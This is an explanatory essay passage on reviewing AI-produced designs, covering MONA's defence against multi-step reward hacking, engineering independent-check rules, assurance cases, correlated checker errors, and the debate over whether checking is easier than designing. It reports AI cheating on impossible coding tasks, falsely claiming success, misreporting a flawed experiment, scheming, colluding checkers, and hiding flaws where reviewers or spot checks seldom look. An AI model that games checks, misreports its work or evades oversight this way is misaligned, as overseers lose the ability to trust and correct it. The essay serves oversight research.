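In each experiment, both methods received the same rewards, so the difference came from whether later rewards influenced earlier steps. The experiments show that MONA can prevent this kind of cheating. But the researchers designed the tasks to make cheating likely, and the two tasks with language models had only two steps each.

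In a further test, the hints about nationality came back when the overseer judged a summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and looking at the result. Approval must therefore not depend on what happens after a step. This rules out scoring a step by completing the solution from it several times, and it limits how engineers could use a solver. If they approve an early choice because the completed design later scores well in simulation, the agent again has a reason to make early choices that help it exploit the solver.

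Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with a learned one. In the best run, the player never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath's run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low figure probably reflects too little training. For the same reason, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

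In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues accept much of Byrnes's objection. They expect the method to earn less measured reward almost by definition, think something like Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn, and advise against using the method on current systems. They reply that a lower measured reward can mean better work when the measure is faulty, as with the easy tests. They also argue that judging a step is easier than thinking of it. The agent can explain its proposal, and the overseer can commission research before answering. In a companion post, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that the agent could still invent new strategies if it could explain why they would work.

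That reply answers the question about the bolts only if the agent can pass on what it has learned from months of work. It also makes persuasion more valuable to the agent. MONA doesn't prevent the agent from cheating within a single step, for example by giving a misleading explanation.

### A design with no short justification

The pixelated metal patterns in radio circuits are a test case for both positions. Suppose an agent has to design the part of an amplifier that combines two signals. A conventional layout is 50% efficient, and a page of calculations explains each part. A pixel pattern is 55% efficient in a solver, but the only known reason is that the solver's equations give that result. For each watt of output, the pattern would produce 0.82 W of heat instead of 1 W.

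A checker that judges each tile would reject the pattern. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step-level reward models beyond mathematics, labels a step bad if checking it takes extensive effort, such as detailed calculations. "Fill this tile with metal" is such a step. An agent trained on these labels would choose the conventional layout and lose five percentage points of efficiency, the kind of loss Byrnes predicts.

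The agent could instead propose a larger step in which it searches the possible patterns with one solver, checks the winner with another and builds a prototype. An overseer can approve this plan without understanding any of the tiles, because the case for it depends on the quality of the solvers and the measurements. In this example, the larger step removes most of the drawback that Byrnes predicts, but it also removes MONA's protection, because the whole search now happens inside one step. The winning pattern may score well because of an error in the first solver, which only the later checks can reveal.

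The larger step works because efficiency is easy to define and measure. No solver can compute the value of the question about the bolts, and it may not be clear until much later in the project whether the question was worth asking. Byrnes's objection is much stronger for choices like that, because the overseer has to repeat much of the agent's work, trust its explanation or do without the idea.

Even with a good measure, the pattern may not be worth the risk. If its extra efficiency is worth G and a hidden fault would cost L, the pattern is worth using only if the added chance of failure is below G/L. In a base station, the gain might be $500 and a failure might mean replacing a $2,000 board, so the limit would be 25%. Eleven successful boards in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below that. On a satellite, the gain might be $50,000 and the loss $50 million,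 which lowers the limit to 0.1%. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take 2,995 trials without a failure, all under realistic conditions. A team that can't run that many would do better to launch the conventional layout, unless someone can work out why the pattern works.

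## Independent review and written justification in engineering practice

Engineers often have to approve designs they did not make, and they had rules for this long before AI. The rules specify who checks a design, how independent the checker must be from the designer, who is responsible for mistakes, and what the designer has to write down.

### Graded checks for highway structures

According to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*, the British government began to require independent approval of nearly all road structures in the 1970s, after several bridges around the world had failed. National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), which a newer edition has replaced, sorts structures into four categories by consequences of failure, design complexity and lifetime cost.

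| Category | Typical structures | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Single spans under 5 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | Simple spans from 5 m to just under 20 m | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | Everything that fits no other category | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | Spans over 50 m, movable bridges, unconventional or novel designs | A team from a separate organisation |

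The designer proposes the category and, for category 3, the checking organisation. An approving authority has to agree to both.

For most structures above category 0, the designer first writes an "Approval in Principle", which records the loads, standards and methods of analysis for the design. The designer, the checker and the authority sign it. The authority does not review calculations at this stage, even if the designer sends them. The designer and checker then do the detailed work and sign certificates, and construction can't start until the authority accepts these.

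The authority's review is therefore closer to validation, and the checker's work is mostly verification. If the agreed document put the loads on a beam in the wrong place, the checker's calculations would probably repeat the mistake. But the checker has a duty to report anything in the document that ought to change, so the mistake might still be caught.

National Highways requires the checker to build separate analytical models without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer, though the two may compare results during the check and use different methods. This takes much more effort than following the designer's calculation. A reviewer who reads the designer's account of a bracket's load path can find an arithmetic error in minutes, but may also accept the designer's assumptions about how the forces act. A checker who starts from the requirements has to work this out independently.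 For an AI's design, it would be sensible to do the separate analysis before reading the model's reasoning.

The category depends on the structure, whoever or whatever designed it. An oddly shaped bridge from an optimisation program would fall into category 3 because it is novel. An ordinary-looking 4 m span would normally fall into category 0 even if a language model had produced it, and a colleague of the person who ran the model could check it. The authority can demand a higher category, which seems reasonable for AI-produced designs until engineers have some record of the mistakes the AI makes on ordinary structures.

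### Who answers for the design

The people who sign Bristol City Council's *Design and Check Certificate* certify that they used "reasonable professional skill and care", not that the structure has no faults. National Highways requires the signatories to have suitable engineering qualifications and experience, so a language model can't sign. One organisation must also take responsibility for the whole design, even if others designed parts of it. The authority's approval does not relieve the designer or the checker of responsibility for errors.

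Designers must also make sure every computer program they use is accurate and suitable for the job. National Highways probably had structural-analysis software in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a language model. An engineer can test a finite-element program on cases with known answers, as Luo and colleagues did. A language model may give different answers to the same request, so good results on test cases are less reassuring, and the engineer has to check each design it produces.

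In Germany, independent checking engineers called *Prüfingenieure*, each recognised by a state, check the structural calculations and drawings for larger or more difficult buildings and inspect the construction work. In many states, the building authority appoints the checking engineer, so the designer has less influence over the choice than under the British rules, where the designer proposes the checker.

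In the United States, licensed engineers may generally seal only work that they did themselves or that others did under their "responsible charge", which means their direct control and personal supervision. The rule is meant to stop engineers from sealing finished drawings after a quick look.

Responsible charge has never required an engineer to do every calculation, since engineers rely on junior staff and software. An engineer who sets the requirements, directs a language model through the alternatives and recomputes the critical results plausibly meets the standard, but one who receives a finished bracket design, reads a fluent rationale and seals the drawing plausibly does not. A bridge component that was produced by a search and that nobody could explain would be a harder case. The engineer might have controlled the search and tested the component thoroughly, yet be unable to justify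 particular details of its shape.

### An assurance case for a bracket

A signature records who is responsible for a design but not why it should work. For systems that can do serious harm, engineers set out the reasons in an assurance case. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses how to apply this practice to AI. It holds that testing is not enough on its own, which fits the calculation of failure-free hours in the section on testing.

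The steel antenna bracket is small enough to work through in full. Suppose the designer has learned about the sideways wind and doubled the arm's thickness to 20 mm. The two bolts are still 100 mm apart, one above the other, in the middle of a base plate 60 mm wide.

- **Claim:** the bracket will hold the antenna safely in any weather at the site.
- **Argument:** the bracket is safe if every part stays within its limit under the 400 N weight of the antenna and ice together with a 400 N sideways wind.
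- **Evidence:** the stress in the arm from both loads is about 113 MPa, below the limit of 235 MPa. The upper bolt carries a pull of 2,000 N, below its limit of 3,000 N.
- **Assumption:** the wall is strong enough to hold the bolts up to that limit.

Both figures are correct for the loads they include, but the bolt figure includes only the weight. The wind also levers the base plate away from the wall, with one vertical edge of the plate as the pivot. The bolts are only 30 mm from that edge, so together they have to resist 200 N·m / 0.03 m, or about 6,700 N. That is more than 3,300 N each, before adding the pull from the weight. The thicker arm solved the first wind problem but does not reduce this load on the bolts. Specialists call a counter-argument like this a defeater.

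Four bolts at the corners of a 100 mm square, on a larger plate, would answer the defeater. The weight then pulls on the upper two bolts with 1,000 N each, and the wind pulls on the two windward bolts with 1,000 N each. The upper windward bolt carries both loads, 2,000 N in total. The designer should keep the defeater and its answer in the case, because someone may later want to save money by removing two bolts.

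Another possible defeater is that the assumption is false. If the wall were old brick from which such bolts pull out at 1,500 N, the bracket would be unsafe even though every calculation was right. A pull test on the actual wall would replace the assumption with evidence.

In an ordinary written report, the wind might appear on page 3 and the bolts on page 7, and a reviewer would have to notice that nobody had connected them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes the same problem in scientific papers. An author flattens a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into prose, and every reader has to reconstruct it. Ma proposes that authors also publish the network as a graph, with links such as "supports" and "contradicts", and has built a prototype.

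The author does the extra work once, and every reader benefits. If drawing the graph takes five hours and saves each reviewer two, it saves time overall once there are three reviewers. A graph of the bracket's case would link the wind to the arm but not to the bolts, and a reviewer could see the missing link at a glance. Ma acknowledges that breaking up an argument well takes expert judgement. A language model could also produce a tidy graph that leaves out the wind altogether, as the bracket's first load path did.

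Language models may be more useful for suggesting defeaters than for writing the case. An engineer can test a suggestion like the one about the bolts with a short calculation, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes. A model that made dozens of wrong suggestions would still be a nuisance, like the models that rejected many correct circuits in Mahmud's tests.

### A machine delivered with its evidence

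Yoav Hollander, chief technology officer of Foretellix, which helps developers test autonomous vehicles, wants AI to deliver this kind of justification along with the design. Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025) sets out the idea ("V&V" stands for verification and validation) for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. For most complex tasks, people would tell such an AI to build and verify a machine that does the task, such as a self-driving car, rather than to do the task itself.

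The machine has a bounded job and can't radically improve itself. If someone wants a better version, the AI has to design it and the whole verification starts again. AI systems and people test the machine in many simulated situations, then write and criticise a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. People decide whether to use the machine. Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, similarly proposes that an AI devise algorithms and that only the verified ones control critical systems.

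Under the proposal, reviewers would examine a fixed design, which is much easier than predicting what a general AI will do with each new request. It would also bring AI under procedures that engineers already know.

Hollander is especially concerned with errors in the specification, or "spec bugs". *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) gives the example of a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had considered that a robot could be unsafe while doing nothing. Such errors seem obvious once found, but nobody can list them all in advance.

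Hollander's main remedy is to mix many kinds of conditions in simulation, such as weather, road layout, equipment faults and other people's behaviour. Random mixing can find problems that need only two or three unusual circumstances at once, without testing every combination. For example, ten conditions with five settings each have almost 10 million combinations, but only 1,125 possible pairs of settings. Each scenario covers 45 of those pairs, so 300 random scenarios will almost certainly include every pair. About 2,000 will almost certainly include every combination of three settings.

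Simulation finds errors only if someone has included the right conditions and checks. Varying the hook positions on the earlier beam would soon have revealed the excessive sag, but the designer who fixed those positions in the specification might not have thought to vary them. A simulation of the delivery robot would count a run as successful even if the robot blocked the wheelchair, if the program checked only for collisions. Hollander suggests also checking for warning signs that come before harm, and using each error found to think of related ones.

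Hollander acknowledges that the method works only if the AI follows the process and accepts a human veto, which nobody can yet reliably ensure. Hollander also notes that several AI agents might collude, that some tasks can't be separated from the AI that performs them, and that competition may push developers to skip part of the verification.

Several people asked how the method could be practical if an AI might scheme, that is, deliberately deceive the people overseeing it. Hollander (2025) replied that scheming could in theory break any form of oversight, but that the method would still catch milder cheating, in which a system exploits a gap in its instructions. It would also give other safety methods an external check on reality. Every simulated run would leave a record that people could easily spot-check, so a scheming AI would always risk being caught, and measures against collusion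 would be stronger.

The size of that risk depends on how often the AI misbehaves. If it hides a dangerous behaviour that appears in one run in 100,000, 500 random spot checks have about a 0.5% chance of finding it. An AI that expected spot checks would have good reason to misbehave rarely, and people would also need records that it couldn't alter. Hollander's later view is consistent with this. Foretellix's *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* says that testing an already misaligned AI resembles security work and is extremely hard, because the AI may cheat to reach its own goals, while testing a mostly aligned AI is more like ordinary safety engineering.

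Hollander explains that companies developing chips and autonomous vehicles have a verification team that works separately from the design team and is often larger. These companies reward the team for finding as many important faults as possible. Hollander proposes that AI systems take part in the design, the testing and the criticism. However, even honest AI systems can make the same mistakes if they are copies of one model, despite having separate jobs.

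### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 10% get past both, and the second checker catches nothing that the first missed.

Working separately does not guarantee independence, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose one fault in ten is hard, and each checker misses 64% of the hard faults and 4% of the others. Each still misses 10% overall, but the share that both miss is

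0.1 × 0.64² + 0.9 × 0.04² = 4.2%.

This is more than four times the rate if their misses were independent, although the checkers never spoke to each other. A third checker of the same kind would reduce it only to 2.6%, compared with 0.1% for three independent checkers. Differences in difficulty may help explain why the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together so often.

A second checker is more valuable if its weaknesses differ from the first's. Suppose the second checker misses only 4% of the faults that are hard for the first, and 10.7% of the rest. It still misses 10% overall, but the two together miss about 0.6%, which is less than they would if their misses were independent.

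| Relation between the two checkers | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| They always miss the same faults | 10% |
| The same faults are hard for both | 4.2% |
| Their misses are independent | 1% |
| The second is good at what the first finds hard | 0.6% |

Review by a separate organisation removes some causes of shared mistakes, such as a common deadline, a common manager or a spreadsheet that everyone in the office copies. It doesn't remove others, such as common training or the requirements that both sides signed. A solver and a person who reads the original request probably complement each other better than two engineers with the same education, because the solver doesn't make arithmetic mistakes and the person can notice a misread span.

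### The same model as designer and checker

When a model checks its own designs, more of the faults are ones it tends to miss, because a designer's misconceptions end up in the design. Suppose a model misses 10% of the faults in other people's designs. Suppose also that half of the faults in its own designs are slips, of which it misses 10%, and the other half come from misconceptions, such as the belief that stronger steel is stiffer, all of which it misses. It would then miss 55% of the faults in its own designs, while anyone who had tested it on other people's designs would expect it to miss 10%.

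Tests written by the same model can also repeat its errors. If the model misreads a beam's span and bases a test on the same misreading, the beam will pass. A fresh copy of the model that starts from the original request might read the span correctly if the first error was a random slip. If something in the wording regularly misleads this model, the copy will probably make the same mistake. A model from another company is a better choice, but it may have learned from much of the same text.

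The research group Epoch AI has seen a model misjudge its own work in this way. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and limited the length of their output too strictly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities, as if the limit were sound. A reviewer who asked why so many answers were missing could have traced the failures to the limit.

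Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch's tasks came from its own research and office work, and the experiment with the missing answers is a single case, so neither result can be used to estimate a rate for engineering designs. A model might also prefer its own output to better work by people. If so, a model asked to choose between its own bracket and an engineer's would favour its own even when the engineer's was better.

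A firm could measure the overlap by collecting 200 known faults from past designs, giving the faulty designs to both checkers separately and counting the faults that both miss. If each misses 10%, independent checkers would both miss about 2 of the 200, while checkers that find the same faults hard would both miss 8 or 9. The faults should be real mistakes by the kind of designer the firm intends to use, since planted faults can be easier to catch, as they were in Mahmud's tests. The shared misses would also help the firm choose its next check. If most of them were misread requirements, a person with the original request would probably catch more than a third model would.

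## Whether checking a design is easier than making one

Independent review works only if a checker can find a design's faults without being more capable than its designer. Plans to delegate design and research to AI systems more capable than people depend on the same condition. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks the condition usually holds. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks it often doesn't hold in the cases where that matters most. They are mainly concerned with AI research, but many of their examples come from engineering.

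### Everyday experience and the halting example

Christiano argues from experience that in almost every field of research and development, recognising good work takes much less effort than producing it. A physicist can see that general relativity explains the known observations without being able to invent the theory. A buyer can test a new graphics processor by running programs on it, which is far easier than building one. Christiano expects the same to hold for someone who has only the processor's design and manufacturing process, but admits to less first-hand experience of that case, which is closer to design review.

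Computer science has an exact version of this intuition. Problems in the class NP have solutions that are easy to check. For example, finding inputs that make a large logic circuit output 1 can take a long search, but anyone given a set of inputs can check it by running the circuit once. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve, which would make checking their solutions easier than finding them. Wentworth replies that NP contains only problems with easily checked solutions, so we can infer little from this belief about other problems.

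With the halting problem, checking is harder than making. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "1" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Christiano answers that a customer doesn't need such a method, because the customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall would struggle to measure one of 6.0000001 inches, but could ask for a taller pile. Engineers do much the same when they ask for a generous safety margin. If a bolt can take 3,000 N and the calculated pull is 2,990 N, the reviewer has to worry about every approximation in the calculation. With a bolt twice as strong, the reviewer can skip most of that work. But this policy also rejects good designs that are hard to check, such as efficient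 pixel patterns that nobody can explain.

Many tasks fall between these examples. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test. Preparation can make checking faster. Reading someone's code for errors is slow, but a thorough set of tests makes each later check quick. If engineers spend 200 hours writing automated load cases for a type of bracket, and this cuts each review from ten hours to one, they will have saved more time than they spent by the 23rd design.

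Wei also expects AI to learn tasks more easily when their results are easier to check, because training depends on those checks. If so, AI will be best at designing for qualities that a solver can compute quickly, such as gain and drag, and less reliable for qualities such as corrosion over thirty years.

### What "checking" can mean

People use the word "checking" for tasks of very different difficulty. Let F(c) mean that a design fails under condition c, and let C be the set of conditions that matter.

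| Task | In symbols | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a reported flaw | F(c) for one given c | One calculation or test |
| Show that there is no flaw | Not F(c), for every c in C | A test of every condition, or an argument that covers them all |
| Decide what to check | Choose C and F | Knowledge of how people will use the device and how such devices fail |

Ruling out flaws can be much harder than confirming one, as the pixelated Doherty amplifiers show. Their patterns had 15 × 15 tiles, and each simulation took about six seconds. Suppose etching faults can add or remove tiles. If someone reports that a fault in two particular tiles ruins the pattern, one simulation confirms it. Showing that no single-tile fault ruins it takes 225 simulations, or about 23 minutes. Checking every pair of tiles takes 42 hours, and every set of three takes 130 days. The simulations for the original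 design took 129 hours, so ruling out triple faults this way would take far more computation than making the design did.

Sometimes a short argument covers every case, as it did for the steel beam under smaller loads, but there is no obvious one for pixel patterns.

Wentworth worries most about deciding what to check. In many fields, much of the skill lies in knowing which questions to ask, so a customer without that skill can't judge the work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for an app to keep track of customers. He could see it was slow and buggy, but he couldn't tell beforehand which developers were competent.

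One reader offered the Moon landings as a counterexample. President Kennedy could not have designed the rocket, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed and come home. That goal was easy to check because the visible result was nearly everything the customer wanted. A bridge that stands on its opening day is harder to check, because the customer also wants it to be standing in fifty years.

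### The air conditioner with one hose

Wentworth's best-known example is a single-hose portable air conditioner that buyers on Amazon rated 4.7 out of 5. It takes in room air, moves heat from one part of that air to the other, and blows the hot part out of the window through the hose. Outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace it. A two-hose machine avoids this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth considered the single-hose design very inefficient and found no review that mentioned the leak, even among the one-star reviews.

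Christiano challenged the example and estimated the share of cooling lost as

(outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature).

The numerator represents the heat that the replacement air brings in, and the denominator represents the heat that the exhaust carries out. With 38 °C outdoors, 21 °C indoors and exhaust at 54 °C, the loss is 17/33, or about half. For 32 °C outdoors and 27 °C indoors, Christiano estimated the loss at 25–30%, which corresponds to exhaust at about 45–49 °C.

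Buyers also had better information than the reviews suggest. The official American rating already accounts for the leak, and single-hose models score about 15% lower on it than similar two-hose ones. Wentworth objects that the rating gives 80% of the weight to conditions in which the outdoor air is only 1.6 °C warmer than the room. The product-review site Wirecutter tested a machine that works with one hose or two and found that the second hose helped slightly, but not enough to matter. However, its tests may not have captured the leak. Some buyers may prefer one hose because it is easier to set up.

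Wentworth then recorded predictions and ran an experiment. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, both Wentworth and Christiano had expected the second hose to help much more than it did, but the metric mostly didn't measure what Wentworth had intended. When compared with a control run, the same data showed 1.4 °C of cooling with one hose and 2.8 °C with two, with the fan on high. A reader who adjusted for changes in outdoor temperature estimated the advantage of two hoses at about 60% on high and 30% on low. Another reader argued that buyers care about other things, such as energy use, noise and the number of days on which one hose isn't enough.

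The episode shows that checking even a household appliance can take a lot of work. Several capable people spent hours on the question, and the experiment's main measure was the wrong one. The episode doesn't establish that buyers were fooled.

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, replied that examples like this miss Christiano's claim, which is that checking a design is easier than making one, not that checking is easy. Hidden faults in a refrigerator would count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing the faults. By this comparison, the air conditioner example supports Christiano, because Wentworth spotted the leak from a picture without having to design a machine.

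Wentworth answers that safety depends on the stronger claim. If people's survival depends on even one property that they can't check, it doesn't help that the others were easy to check. The two positions are compatible, because Shah is comparing effort and Wentworth is concerned about what the check misses. Suppose a design takes 400 hours to make and a 40-hour review catches 90% of its serious faults. The review takes a tenth of the effort but misses 10% of the serious faults, which may be acceptable for a garden antenna and far from acceptable for an aircraft.

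### How the designer affects the check

A careless designer makes mistakes without trying to hide them. There are often several, so a reviewer who finds one has reason to look for others. If a design has ten faults scattered at random among 200 parts, a reviewer who examines 40 parts has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. A single honest mistake can still be hard to see. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

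Training can make mistakes harder to find even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers don't notice. Suppose that 10 of every 100 designs from a model are sound, 85 have obvious faults, and 5 have subtle faults that the reviewer misses. The reviewer catches 94% of the faulty designs. Training then rewards whatever the reviewer approves, until the model stops producing obvious faults and produces only the other two kinds of design, in the same proportion as before. The model is now much better, since two-thirds of its designs are sound, but the reviewer catches none of the faulty ones. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but the 94% depended on the kinds of mistake the model made before training.

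The ratio can get worse if subtle faults are easier to learn than sound work, which is more likely when the task is very hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. An engineering team may create a similar situation if it sets a specification that no design can meet.

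Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI system testing whether another model schemes might name the test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to that model.

A designer that deliberately hides a flaw can leave only one and put it where reviewers seldom look. If the reviewer always examines the same 40 of the 200 parts, the designer can hide the flaw in one of the other 160, and the reviewer will never find it. If the reviewer picks the 40 at random and keeps the choice secret, the chance of finding it rises to 20%, still far below the 90% for the careless designer.

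Christiano accepts that an attacker needs only one weak point while a defender has to cover them all. He proposes having other AI systems search for flaws, so that people only have to confirm the flaws those systems report. It is very hard to tell whether software is secure, but much easier to confirm a correct report of a security hole. Christiano looked at entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

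Wentworth is less confident and points to juries, which often fail to recognise a good argument even when a lawyer explains it. People would also rarely notice flaws they can't recognise, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Christiano replies that researchers can look for intermediate cases, in which confirming a flaw takes ten hours or a hundred. Flaws in physical devices are easier to confirm because someone can often demonstrate them. To check a report that a sideways load of 400 N pulls out a bolt, an engineer can apply that load to a spare bracket.

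### Plans that rely on unknown facts

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that people could not check the plans that matter most. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised version of the essay, concerns "pivotal acts", which are actions big enough to prevent anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. The argument about checking runs roughly as follows:

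- An AI that can plan such an act considers options that people don't, and knows things about the world that they don't.
- Its plan relies on those things, and the plan's effects depend on a world that people only partly understand.
- People therefore can't work out the effects from their own knowledge. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field.

Yudkowsky concludes that if a plan is powerful enough to save the world, people can't make sure it is safe by checking it first. He compares such a check to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

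If they managed to build the machine, though, they could feel the cold air coming out of it. They would be much less able to notice a harmful effect they had no concept of. The chemists who introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 did not know that these gases could damage the ozone layer, which researchers worked out only in 1974. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for unwanted side effects and for plans that nobody can try on a small scale first.

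Christiano replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, but he called the claim that people couldn't check an AI's plans probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because it doesn't fit experience in research and development.

Also, a safety check only has to rule out unacceptable effects, while the argument requires a reviewer to predict every effect. A logic solver can prove that a circuit always adds correctly even if nobody understands its layout, and conservation of energy limits how much a solar structure can collect, whatever its shape. But these guarantees cover only properties that someone can state precisely, and nobody knows how to state "does no serious harm to the world" precisely.

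Yudkowsky doubts that a second AI could be relied on to check the design, because very capable systems might cooperate against the people relying on them. For example, a design could contain a hidden benefit for the AI that checks it. This risk requires a checker with goals of its own, so it does not apply to a conventional solver.

Shah thinks that if AI improves gradually, the case for handing alignment research over to AI depends less on easy checking than Wentworth believes. Suppose people have AI systems twice as capable as themselves and need to align systems four times as capable. If they have failed to align the first systems, more research by people alone is unlikely to change much. If they have succeeded, using those systems improves their chances of aligning the next ones. Bowkis and colleagues describe a possibility that Shah's reasoning leaves out, in which the first systems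 produce mistaken research that everyone believes, without sabotaging anything.

### Judging the designer as well as the design

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating work by its output and by the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow the mathematics in a string theory textbook may still trust it because professors wrote it. Most evaluation combines the two. National Highways, for instance, requires both a check of the calculations and qualified people to make them.

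People usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they have less evidence that an AI is. They can look at how the AI behaves on tasks they can check, or inspect its internal workings, but either way they have to judge whether good behaviour will carry over to tasks they can't check. A long run of sound brackets from an AI is good evidence about its other brackets of that kind, but weak evidence about its satellite hinges. An AI that hides flaws could also behave well whenever it expects a thorough check, so Carlsmith treats detecting such scheming as an especially important part of judging the process.

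Carlsmith also divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. The first aims to improve a number. The second is ordinary science, where people have to interpret results but can test their interpretations with further experiments. The third is conceptual work, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where people can only think and argue. In engineering, improving antenna gain is close to the first kind, and studying metal fatigue is close to the second. Judging whether a specification covers everything that matters can be closer to the third until the device has been in use for some time.

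Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, partly because the aim is AI at the level of top human experts, not far beyond it. These systems could run many experiments on better ways to judge conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. They point out that even routine experiments involve many judgement calls, and that repeated experiments are a less dependable safeguard in alignment than in physics, where later experiments usually expose a mistake. A mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. Engineers can find most mistakes safely by testing prototypes, but this is harder for devices such as spacecraft that they can't fully test in advance.

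Combining results is also difficult, because analyses that rely on the same model of a material can all share its errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to contain more shared errors, because copies of an AI model have the same training and may produce far more studies than people can compare.

### Models judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models judge work that has no quick objective test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the benchmark, models must say which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

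Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

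The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If all 19 had been guessing independently, there would have been about an even chance of the best one scoring at least this well. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real ability.

The models also had biases that would matter in a design review. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs. A model with the same bias might rate a design whose description closely follows the request above one that would work better.

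These scores measure agreement with people's preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges had too few resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers initially had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each. *TASTE* also doesn't compare the effort of judging a proposal with that of writing one, so it can't settle the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth.

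For physical designs, it is most relevant to early choices, such as which of two antenna concepts to develop before anyone has simulated either. It is much less relevant to whether a finished antenna reaches 3 dBic, which can be measured. Some alignment research tasks also have measurable results. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct specific faults in a model, one at a time. They train the model for about 30 minutes, and a benchmark then measures whether the fault has become less common, so nobody has to judge how promising the idea sounded.
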